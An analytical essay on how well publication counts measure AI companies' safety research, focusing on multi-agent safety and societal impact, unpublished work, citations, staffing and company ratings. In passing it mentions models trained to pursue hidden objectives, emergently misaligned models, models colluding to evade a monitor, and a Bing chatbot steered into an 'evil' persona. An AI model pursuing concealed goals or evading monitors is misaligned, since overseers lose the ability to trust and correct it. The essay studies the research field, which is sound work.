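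A separate problem with the company-website count is that it covers different periods for different companies. An overall average for OpenAI would include five years before Anthropic's first item and seven years before Google DeepMind's. The author avoids this problem by plotting a separate curve for each company, so readers can compare the companies at the same date.

### Multi-agent research before 2022

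The early years add few safety papers overall, but they were important for multi-agent research at DeepMind. Three of the works that Delaney and colleagues cite on the subject appeared in the 13 months before their window opened. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the field's founding agenda, came out in December 2020. Allan Dafoe wrote it mostly with DeepMind researchers. The preprint on social norms by Vinitsky and colleagues followed in June 2021, and the first Melting Pot paper in July 2021.

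Even with an earlier starting date, each of these papers would still have had to meet the mapping's other rules, and reviewers might have decided that a general agenda for cooperation was not about large-scale risks. The 2025 comparison starts early enough to cover all three, but its filter for language models would probably have excluded them.

Google DeepMind's publications index starts in 2023, so a history of the company's multi-agent research based on that index would miss both versions of *Melting Pot*, the company's best-known test suite in the area. The second version, *Melting Pot 2.0*, dates from November 2022.

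### Would the zero survive a later window?

Applying the mapping's rules to later papers gives a rough answer. The papers discussed here are examples rather than a new count, which would require repeating the search for all eleven categories and all three companies. Most come from Google DeepMind, whose public index makes its papers easy to find, so they don't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic has published on multi-agent safety.

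*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is the paper most likely to qualify. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, could emerge from a network of less capable agents that pass work to one another. Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

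Their example is a financial report. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and the agent that assigned the work writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. A network with enough agents and enough different skills might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because there is no single system to test and no obvious point at which the change happens.

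To reduce the danger, they propose that agents trade with one another in markets kept separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. These markets are part of a design with four layers of protection: market rules, safeguards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The market rules might, for example, require a person to approve an agent's code or payments before they affect anything outside the market.

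All five authors work at Google DeepMind and the title contains the word "safety", so the paper would pass the mapping's arXiv search if the search covered a longer period. It might still fall outside the mapping's scope, because Delaney and colleagues excluded research that reduces risk by changing the setting in which AI systems operate, and an insulated market is such a setting. But their multi-agent category explicitly covers harm that arises only from the combination of several systems, which is the paper's main subject. They would probably have included it, and it fits multi-agent safety better than any other category.

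Three months earlier, four of the same five researchers and three other colleagues had published *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a closely related paper on markets in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for people. One risk it discusses is that a crash among the agents could spread to the human economy, as might have happened on a larger scale in the 2010 flash crash. Another is that people with more capable agents would get better deals, which could widen inequality.

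The first author is again at Google DeepMind, but the title contains no obvious safety term, so the arXiv search would probably miss the paper. It could still qualify if the company's website linked to it. The other paper has the same first author and an overlapping subject, but the search would probably find it because its title includes the word "safety". Extending the window therefore helps, but the search would probably still miss relevant papers without safety terms in their titles.

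Hammond and colleagues' February 2025 report on multi-agent risks would fail the first-author rule, so it too would need a link on the company's website.

Google DeepMind's *Publications* page does list other relevant papers, including *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (March 2026) and *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (June 2026). Judging by their titles, both are about cooperation or conflict. The second seems more likely to concern large-scale risks, but a reviewer would have to read the abstract to be sure. A third paper, also from June 2026, is about a language model that helps a group of people decide how to allocate money to charity. That is cooperative AI in the broad sense, but probably not multi-agent safety.

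A repeat of the mapping up to the present would therefore probably find at least one multi-agent paper and perhaps three. Multi-agent safety would no longer be an empty category, but it could easily still be one of the smallest. At the old rate of 80 safety papers in 31 months, the three companies would have published about 67 more between August 2024 and September 2026. One multi-agent paper would be 1.5% of those and three would be 4.5%. If the companies had doubled their rate, the shares would be about 0.7% and 2.2%.

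### Later research on societal impact

Since the mapping closed, Anthropic has published several studies of how people use its models. It described its analysis tool Clio in December 2024 and launched the Economic Index in February 2025. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites the Index as a sign that leading AI companies are starting to bring economic expertise into AI development.

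OpenAI followed in September 2025 with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), which sorted conversations by purpose and found that most were unrelated to work. In May 2026, Google DeepMind listed a paper on whether retraining American workers reduced their exposure to automation, and in September it listed *Economic Policy for AGI*.

Repeating the mapping with dates extended to the present would probably still leave out all of these works. Delaney and colleagues excluded research on systems already in use, which covers Clio, the Economic Index and the ChatGPT study. Work on economic policy would not count either, because it is not technical research on safe AI development.

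The 2025 comparison has a broader scope, and Clio and the first Economic Index report appeared within its window, but neither fits any of its high-risk areas. The ChatGPT study appeared six months after the window closed. A longer window would increase the total number of generative-AI papers but probably not the number in any high-risk area, so the companies' 4% would fall very slightly. An update with the same search terms could show a declining share even while the companies were publishing more about the effects of their products.

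Research on manipulation might be slightly more likely to be counted. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe what Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team has done since August 2024. They mention that the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will handle severe risks from its models, and they cite a partner team's paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The comparison doesn't search for "manipulation", so it would find this paper only if the title or abstract contained one of its search terms. The mapping might count the paper under safety evaluations if the reviewers considered the harm large enough.

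### Were the forecasts right?

Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built agents, but they doubted that the incentives to study it would change much. They were right about its relevance. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, treats the subject as urgent because agents that can use tools and communicate are spreading rapidly.

The second part is harder to judge. The forecast rested largely on the difficulty of assigning blame. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this difficulty, which they call a "problem of many hands", but they treat it as a reason to design safeguards. They also study networks of agents from many sources, where a company's incentive to work on the problem should be weakest. So at least some company researchers will work on it even when their employer might escape blame.

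However, these papers require few resources to produce. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a framework for future networks, and writing it did not require persuading rival companies to test their agents together. Delaney and colleagues expected the practical obstacles to arise in that kind of joint research. A few papers that offer arguments and designs are consistent with their prediction that progress might be slow.

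The review by Shah and Farquhar also supports the forecast. Their team is Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, and their summary covers a period that starts almost exactly where the mapping's ends. It has sections on monitoring and control, alignment, interpretability, the supervision of more capable systems, alignment tests, severe risks and the theory of agency, but none on multi-agent safety. The team also studies debate between AI systems, but that work would fall under human feedback in the mapping.

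Control was the mapping's other empty category, but Delaney and colleagues expected it to grow faster than multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind has since published an AI Control Roadmap and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a study of the practical problems of monitoring models in use. It has also built monitoring into agents that its staff use. The prediction seems to have been correct, at least at Google DeepMind.

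The forecast for model organisms of misalignment has been less accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected the legal and reputational risks of building deliberately flawed models to deter companies, though they thought Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach, might continue anyway.

Anthropic did continue to publish research of this kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked several teams to identify that aim. But OpenAI also published such research. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models to give bad answers in narrow subjects and studied why the models then misbehaved more generally.

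A company other than Anthropic published the second example despite the expected risks. The paper might not increase the category's total, though, because the researchers also examined the models' internal workings, and someone who had to choose one label could reasonably choose interpretability. Two papers are also too few to show a trend. The conference tracker lists only five papers on model organisms from any organisation in all its years, so the approach was still rare at those conferences.

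Some of the relevant research may also be in papers the companies did not lead. Shah and Farquhar report that their team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. The mapping's rules could exclude many such papers, so a full test of either forecast would have to check them too.

### Incomplete years and late entries

The last year in a count is often incomplete. The tracker's 2026 total of 999 safety papers excludes NeurIPS but already exceeds the 744 from all three conferences in 2025, so comparing the totals understates the growth. Comparing percentages is more reliable because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

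The record of who wrote the 2026 papers is even less complete. The compilers could not retrieve the full texts of 45 ICML papers whose titles had changed between the first and final versions. These papers count towards the 2026 total, but not towards the figures for any company that contributed to them.

Records can also appear late. Google DeepMind's index dates *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* to 15 July 2026, but Shah and Farquhar say the company used the paper's tests in its risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The research was evidently in use about eight months before its index date. A count of the company's papers through 2025 based on index dates would omit it.

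Late records may have affected the 2025 comparison too. Its first working paper came out in April 2025, weeks after its window closed, so the newest papers had little time to reach OpenAlex. In a category as small as multi-agent safety, one late record could change the count from zero to one.

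## How much research stays unpublished, and how could that distort the counts?

Neither the 2024 mapping nor the 2025 comparison estimates how much research the companies leave unpublished. Unpublished research lowers a company's paper counts, but it distorts each subject's share of the total only when the company is more willing to publish on some subjects than on others. If a company published a tenth of its work on every subject, its counts would be far too low, but its shares would still be about right.

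### Why a company might not publish

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for leaving safety research unpublished. Methods that make a model safer sometimes make it more capable too, so publishing them helps competitors, and foreign governments can also read them. The details of a defence can help people defeat it. Researchers may also not want to write a paper. Liability is another reason, since a company's own research can show that it knew about a danger.

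They add in a footnote that these reasons vary by subject. Interpretability research is fairly unproblematic to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer kept private. This could affect the mapping's ranking. Suppose the companies published half of their robustness research and all of their other research. The mapping's ten robustness papers would then represent 20 pieces of work, and robustness would make up 22% of the total instead of 12.5%, slightly ahead of interpretability at 21%.

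For multi-agent research, commercial value is probably the strongest reason for secrecy. A company that sells AI agents wants them to divide up work and negotiate well, and a method that achieves this is a product feature. Some of the research is also a security risk, since a paper on how two models can collude to get past a monitor would be useful to an attacker. Liability matters most when all the agents come from one company, because it is then clear whom to blame. The effort of writing a paper matters too, since an engineer who discovers that a product's agents keep undoing each other's work can fix the fault without writing one.

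The main risk in publishing societal-impact research is an unwelcome finding, since the research rarely shows competitors how to build a better model. A company that measures how many users have become dependent on its chatbot creates evidence that could be used against it in court, and a forecast of job losses could make regulation more likely. Commercial secrecy applies mainly to the data, because a detailed study of how customers use a product also reveals to competitors who the customers are. Security concerns apply mainly to research on misuse, because an account of how a company caught one propaganda campaign may help the next one avoid detection.

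Companies may also publish research to improve their reputation. Delaney and colleagues think that impressive interpretability research helps companies recruit, and a study showing that a chatbot saves people time at work is good advertising.

### What is known about the companies' rules

The most detailed account is Heikkilä and Morris's April 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Their sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Researchers also said the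 company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

If the scientists are right, the effect on the counts depends on which papers the rules hold back. "Strategic" papers are more likely to be about building better models than about safety. Holding them back would make safety research a larger share of what remains and tend to raise the 4% in the 2025 comparison, which is a share of all generative-AI papers. Multi-agent research could be held back more than other safety work. For example, an experiment in which Google's agents bargain with OpenAI's would show which company's agents got the worse deal, and either result could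 be awkward under the rules the scientists describe.

An embargo also delays papers, though it doesn't necessarily stop them. The 2025 comparison closed in March 2025, so a six-month embargo would have kept out any affected paper that was ready after September 2024.

Strauss and colleagues found "some evidence" that the number of public generative-AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. To help explain the drop, they cite the *Financial Times* story and suggest that DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of a product, Gemini.

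Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for the whole pattern. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also showed notable declines, which Google's rules can't explain. The three conferences in the conference tracker accepted about a third more papers that year than the year before, so it would be surprising if three leading universities had really lost interest in generative AI. Missing or late records in OpenAlex could have produced some of the fall. Even a real fall would not show that Google DeepMind had withheld safety papers, because the yearly figures cover all generative-AI research.

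A company may also publish less because it does less research. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. Researchers who move to product work may have fewer results to publish, even if the company withholds nothing.

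The evidence that Google has reviewed papers according to their subject is firmer. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had begun reviewing studies on "sensitive topics". After Google ousted two prominent researchers and rejected their work, executives at a staff meeting promised a new questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said that most papers would not need extra vetting. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* bases this on a recording of the meeting, which two sources confirmed. The 2025 comparison covers all of Google from January 2020, so this review could have affected its figures. The recording doesn't establish how many papers the review stopped or changed.

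The reports about OpenAI deal more directly with societal impacts. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI was disbanding AGI Readiness, a team led by Miles Brundage that included an economic research group, and moving its members to other teams. The reorganisation alone doesn't show that OpenAI held back any findings.

In December 2025, *Wired* reported allegations from four sources that OpenAI had become "guarded" about publishing negative findings on AI's economic effects. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI says it has only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's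 *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

There is stronger evidence for the departures and the message than for the reason behind them. OpenAI does publish on AI and employment. Its report *The AI jobs transition framework* covers the subject and includes a note from the company's chief economist. But that report doesn't disprove the allegation, which is only about negative findings. Suppose a company finishes four studies of employment, two encouraging and two alarming, and publishes only the encouraging ones. A count of papers by subject would record two papers on employment and would not show that the other two studies existed.

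In autumn 2025, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) would have to pass additional checks before publishing. Meta was also pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that might help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, was upset enough to consider resigning as its chief scientist. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts could be true, since an extra review can delay or discourage papers without forbidding any.

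None of these reports is about Anthropic, and none gives the number of papers a company stopped. They make selective publication at the other three companies more believable, but they can't be used to correct a count.

### How a share changes

The size of the distortion depends on two quantities. Let *s* be a subject's share of all the research a company finishes, and let *r* be the publication rate for that subject divided by the rate for everything else. Then

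published share = (*r* × *s*) ÷ (*r* × *s* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose that 5% of the research is on multi-agent safety and that the company is half as likely to publish it as other work:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.026

If a company is half as likely to publish its research on a subject as its other research, a subject that receives 5% of its effort appears to receive 2.6%. Counts overstate a subject's share if the company favours publishing on it because it helps the company's reputation. For example, if studies of how its products benefit workers receive 5% of its effort and are twice as likely to be published, they appear to receive 9.5%. The table shows these cases for a company that finishes 1,000 pieces of research, 50 of them on the subject, and publishes 40% of the rest.

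| Publication rate for the subject | Papers on the subject | Other papers | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (half the rate for other work) | 10 | 380 | 2.6% |
| 40% (the same rate) | 20 | 380 | 5.0% |
| 80% (twice the rate) | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |

A fairly small difference in publication rates could explain the gap between companies and universities in the 2025 comparison. The high-risk areas make up 4.4% of the companies' papers and 6.1% of the universities'. If both groups devote 6.1% of their research to these areas and the universities publish research in every area at the same rate, the companies would only have to publish their high-risk research at about 70% of their usual rate for its share to fall to 4.4%. But if Google's embargo mainly holds back papers on building better models, the companies' true share could be below 4.4%.

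The formula can't correct the mapping's count of zero multi-agent safety papers, because a published share of zero gives a true share of zero for any value of *r* above zero. But it can show how surprising that count is. If 5% of the companies' safety research were on multi-agent safety, and they published it at the same rate as their other safety research, the chance of finding no such paper among 80 would be about 1 in 60. If they published it at half that rate, the chance would be about 1 in 8. A zero would be even more likely if the search missed relevant papers.

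### Incentives as a correction

Delaney and colleagues assessed the companies' incentives partly to adjust for unpublished research. A company with few papers on a topic may have private research if it has strong reasons to study the topic, but the gap is more likely to be real if its reasons are weak. One example is honest AI, which had three papers. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do more of this research if it goes well, and think they might not publish it, because truthful systems are more useful.

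Considering companies' incentives is more sensible than assuming that unpublished research doesn't exist, but it still relies on judgement. Delaney and colleagues don't say how many private projects a strong incentive implies, so there is no corrected share to compare with the published one. Someone who gave more weight to regulation, or less to reputation, could draw a different conclusion from the same 80 papers.

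The incentives to do research can also differ from the incentives to publish it. Safety research improves a company's reputation only if people hear about it. If the main benefit is a better product, the company may gain more by keeping the research private. Delaney and colleagues thought that multi-agent research would be useful to companies but would do little for their reputations. They mostly took the weak incentives as a sign that progress would be slow, but their assessment fits about as well with companies doing the research and not publishing it.

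### What would measure the gap?

Companies could address this most directly by disclosing their internal projects. A company could record each project when it begins, with its subject and the number of people assigned, and later note whether it led to a publication. To protect its plans, it could release only the yearly totals for each subject, after a delay. Those totals would give the publication rates used in the formula. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's labels, and a project called "agent reliability" might or might not concern interactions between agents.

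Outsiders could survey staff without management's cooperation. They could ask researchers how many projects they finished in the past year, on which subjects, how many they published and why they held back the rest. But people with a grievance might be the most eager to answer, and others might be afraid to.

Some DeepMind employees in London have contracts that forbid them for life from criticising the company, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google has said it won't enforce the clause against people who leave, and it has dropped the lifetime restriction for new employees. Existing contracts have not changed, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* points out. The clause covers criticism, not the review of papers, but an employee might reasonably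 hesitate to tell a survey that a manager had blocked a study.

OpenAI's staff may be cautious too. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns, Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. The researchers dispute its account. Either way, a survey would need to be anonymous and ask for numbers rather than details.

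Audits could check the answers against internal records. The access that Strauss and colleagues propose would not be enough, because it covers how products behave, not what research staff work on. But some outsiders are already getting more access. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic's employees are to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

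These arrangements are meant to assess safety, but an auditor with similar access could sample projects at random and find out whether each one ended in a paper, an internal memo or nothing. If a company withheld its model designs, the auditor could probably still count societal-impact projects but might miss some work on how agents coordinate. The company's control over the results could be a bigger problem. METR says that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from the pilot, so an auditor of unpublished research would need the company to agree in advance that it could publish the totals for each subject.

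## Do the counts show that companies neglect these areas?

"Neglect" could mean that companies publish little on a subject, less than other researchers do, or less than the risk warrants, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A thorough search and count is enough to show that companies publish little on a subject. For multi-agent safety, this evidence is fairly good. The 2024 mapping missed some relevant papers, but even a generous recount adds only about four in 31 months. Unpublished research doesn't affect the claim that companies publish little, but it matters if someone infers that they also do little research on the subject.

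Showing that companies publish less than others do requires applying the same search, dates and categories to both groups. A count of papers alone can't show that companies publish less than the risk warrants, because that also requires estimating how much harm is likely and how much of it more research would prevent.

### Do companies publish less than other researchers?

If 1.9% of the companies' papers were on multi-agent safety, the same share as in the conference tracker, we would expect about 1.5 such papers among the mapping's 80, and there would be about a one-in-five chance of finding none.

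If the companies published at half the conference rate, the chance of finding none would be 46%. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should therefore favour the lower one after seeing the zero, but only by about two to one. This is only a guide, because the conferences and the mapping cover different dates and kinds of publication.

The calculation can also run the other way, to find the largest true share that is reasonably compatible with a count of zero. Calling that share *p* and using the usual 5% cut-off,

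(1 − *p*)^80 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.037

Finding no multi-agent papers among 80 is compatible with a true share of up to 3.7%, nearly twice the conference rate. But this bound assumes a random sample of the companies' safety papers, and the mapping's sample was not random. Its title search probably missed multi-agent papers more often than others, so the true share could be higher still. One team may also write several papers on the same subject, which makes a count of zero more likely than it would be if papers were independent.

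By the same 5% standard, the companies would have to publish 154 safety papers with none on multi-agent safety before the conference rate became implausible. If they kept publishing at the rate the mapping recorded, they would have published about 147 by September 2026. A repeat of the mapping would probably find one to three multi-agent papers among them. Even one would not be surprisingly few, since the conference rate would produce one or none about 22% of the time. So there is no good evidence that multi-agent safety makes up a smaller share of the companies' published safety research than of other researchers'.

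For societal impact, the 2025 comparison applies the same search to companies and universities. The results support the claim that companies publish less on misinformation, since chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in rates. They don't support that claim for persuasion and similar behaviour, where the rates are about equal.

### How good are the papers?

In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, one reader took the small number of company papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". He did not dispute the conclusion, and thought outside researchers had probably produced more safety progress in total, but he was judging the research by its quality as well as its quantity. A count gives ten papers that nobody uses more weight than one paper that changes how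 every company tests its agents, even though the one is worth more.

Stein-Perlman agrees that counting is crude, but says it is the best technique in use, apart perhaps from asking friends for their impressions. To do better, he compiled his own list of company safety papers, with stricter standards than the mapping's, and planned to have safety researchers score each paper. He gave up largely because he expected trouble finding scorers.

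Finding quality scores would not have solved every problem, because researchers may score work in their own field higher, and a small field has few people qualified to judge it. Scores also can't raise a count of zero. They would be most useful for a subject with two or three papers, where it matters a lot whether one is excellent.

The best defence of counting is that other people can check and repeat it. Delaney and colleagues published their list and code, so Arthur Conmy could name the interpretability papers they had missed. He could not have corrected a general impression that way. Even an incomplete count can reveal a trend. A search that misses about half of the papers every year still shows whether the number is rising. But repeating a count also repeats its mistakes. If Delaney and colleagues ran their title search again, it would still miss *Melting Pot 2.0*.

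### Do citations change the picture?

Citations are a rough measure of influence that doesn't require anyone to score the papers. Counting citations instead of papers makes the companies look much more important. In the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, the companies published 30% of the generative-AI papers but received 60% of the citations.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
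| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| High-risk areas, share of papers | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| High-risk areas, share of citations | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Behavioural papers | 6 | 16 |
| Citations to behavioural papers | 581 | 198 |
| Misinformation papers | 8 | 53 |
| Citations to misinformation papers | 548 | 1,385 |

Popular subjects do not fully explain the companies' advantage in citations. After allowing for subject, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

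However, counting citations instead of papers hardly changes the share that goes to the high-risk areas, which is still smaller for the companies than for the universities. It does change how the two groups' total contributions compare. On behavioural topics, for example, the companies wrote fewer papers than the universities but received almost three times as many citations. One could reasonably conclude that the companies had done more to shape research on persuasion and sycophancy, though with only six papers, a single popular one could account for most of the difference.

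Citation counts are also biased against neglected subjects. An interpretability paper can be cited by hundreds of later papers on interpretability, while an equally good paper on collusion between AI agents has far fewer later papers to cite it. Weighting papers by citations would therefore make a small field look even smaller. Researchers may also cite a company's paper just because they use its model. Strauss and colleagues add that citations don't measure originality, since companies often refine ideas that began in universities. One of their examples, the transformer design behind today's language models, is an odd choice because it came mainly from researchers at Google.

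### Counts in company ratings

Public ratings of AI companies also use publication counts. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded eight companies and gave the number of safety publications from each. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) did the same for nine companies.

The count is one of 37 indicators in the 2026 edition. It belongs to a group of four called "Existential Safety", alongside each company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use and its support for outside researchers. Independent experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for the whole group, weighing the four indicators as they like. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades for this group and five others. If the experts weighed the four indicators equally, the count would contribute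 about 4% of the overall grade (¼ × ⅙).

| Company | Publications, 2025 edition | Publications, 2026 edition | Existential Safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 19 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 6 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 4 | F |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 each | 0 each | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0 | F |

The experts evidently did not grade by the count alone. Google DeepMind has 12 more publications than OpenAI but received a lower grade, and Meta, with nine publications, received the same F as companies with none.

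The counts are based mostly on Stein-Perlman's list, which covers work up to July 2025. The institute's staff extended it to May 2026 and added companies that he had not covered. Stein-Perlman mostly ignored papers written with outside researchers, and he described his choices about what to include as somewhat inconsistent.

These counts are weak evidence of whether companies neglect multi-agent or societal research. The institute includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and gives interpretability, supervision of advanced models and several other subjects as examples. It doesn't name multi-agent safety, though a paper on it might qualify. The grading sheet gives totals by year but not by subject. A company could publish ten studies of how chatbots affect employment without adding to its total, and ignoring interactions between agents wouldn't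 reduce that total.

The yearly figures show how a repeated count can be useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 34 publications in 2024 and 38 in 2025, an increase of 12%, while the number of safety papers in the conference tracker doubled. Company research may therefore be growing more slowly than the field, although the change of compiler in mid-2025 could have affected the figures.

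The institute gives two reasons for counting publications. The first is that they reflect investment in safety, but all the objections about unpublished and low-quality work apply to this reason. The second is that publishing lets outsiders examine the findings and build on them, and for that purpose the count should exclude research that a company keeps to itself.

### Staff, vacancies and money

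Staff numbers might measure effort more directly than papers do. The companies would not give Olson these numbers for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the version in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

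The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included some people with vague job titles and fellows on temporary contracts, but it could not find staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic, with an estimated 119 safety staff, said that safety was part of all its key teams' work. If so, a count of specialists will miss much of the effort, just as a count of safety papers misses safety research that isn't labelled as such.

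The estimate also doesn't break the 373 people down by subject. If their work were divided among subjects in the same proportions as conference papers, about seven of them would be working on multi-agent safety. That number could double if one more team called itself a safety team.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) guess that "no more than fifty people" worldwide are studying emergent multi-agent failures full-time. They don't explain how they arrived at the number, and they have an interest in the subject. The lead author works for a company that insures AI systems, several co-authors work for other insurers or brokers, and the report urges the insurance industry to pay for this kind of research.

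The guess of fifty is still plausible. If the 45 multi-agent papers in the conference tracker had four authors each, they could have had up to 180 different authors, but many of those people would have spent most of their time on other work. If the guess is right, hardly anyone studies the subject full-time, in companies or outside them, so the figure wouldn't show that companies neglect it more than others do.

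Job advertisements might show a change of direction before any papers appear. Epoch AI, the research group behind *Leading AI companies*, keeps a daily archive of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that over a year, sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

That doesn't mean the companies were hiring fewer safety researchers. If Anthropic had kept the same mix among its other vacancies, the growth in sales vacancies alone would have cut safety's share of all vacancies by about a sixth, and the number of safety vacancies could still have risen. Epoch AI also warns that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. Someone could search the archive for roles that mention interactions between agents, but many of those would probably involve building products rather than making them safe.

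The companies' stated priorities for outside researchers are more specific evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic's fellowship covers subjects including the supervision of advanced models, interpretability, security and the welfare of AI systems. Google DeepMind's research fund has a similar list. Neither list includes multi-agent safety.

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence is even clearer evidence. It identifies four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but concentrates on technical approaches to the first two. Harm that arises from interactions between systems, with no single system at fault, fits best under structural risks. The plan therefore suggests, without relying on search terms in titles, that multi-agent safety was a low priority for the researchers who wrote it.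 It isn't evidence about the priorities of the company's separate team for game theory and multi-agent research.

Companies include societal impact among their priorities more often. In 2023, Anthropic named evaluating societal impact as one of its six long-term research areas. OpenAI offers outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits to study responsible deployment and societal impact, though the credits cover model use and not a researcher's time. OpenAI has made a larger commitment to alignment, with $7.5 million for a fund that supports independent research on misaligned AI. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, since the $1,000 is a limit per application and the $7.5 million is a total.

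### How much research does the risk warrant?

A company could match the conference rate of 1.9% and still do too little multi-agent research, because the whole field may neglect the subject. A company could also publish less than others for good reasons. Academics can buy access to models from several companies and test how they interact, without the antitrust and secrecy problems that rival companies would face. Companies might reasonably leave that work to academics and study what happens when thousands of copies of one model work together inside the company, which outsiders can't easily observe.

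For research on societal impact, this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. The companies hold the data on how people use their products, so an equal rate of papers on behavioural topics could still mean they are doing too little.

Trout and colleagues argue that too little multi-agent research gets done because no single company has enough reason to pay for it. If one company works out how to stop a failure from spreading through a network of agents, all the others benefit too. This is a good reason to expect a shortfall, and it doesn't depend on a publication count, but it doesn't establish how much research would be enough.

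The answer depends partly on how much harm is likely, which is still very uncertain. Trout and colleagues describe a small early example from 2023, when people persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot could search the web, so it found those posts in later conversations, and the persona became easier to bring out, though nobody had designed it to work that way. More recently, agents on a social network for AI agents have tried to police one another and have reinforced each other's faulty reasoning. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incidents they knew of were short-lived and caused no catastrophic losses, and that it is too early to say how often serious incidents will happen.

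There is already evidence of serious harm from some societal risks. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The suits are allegations, and their number partly reflects how many people use chatbots. Still, they make it easier to argue for more research on emotional dependence than on interacting agents, where the worst outcomes remain hypothetical.

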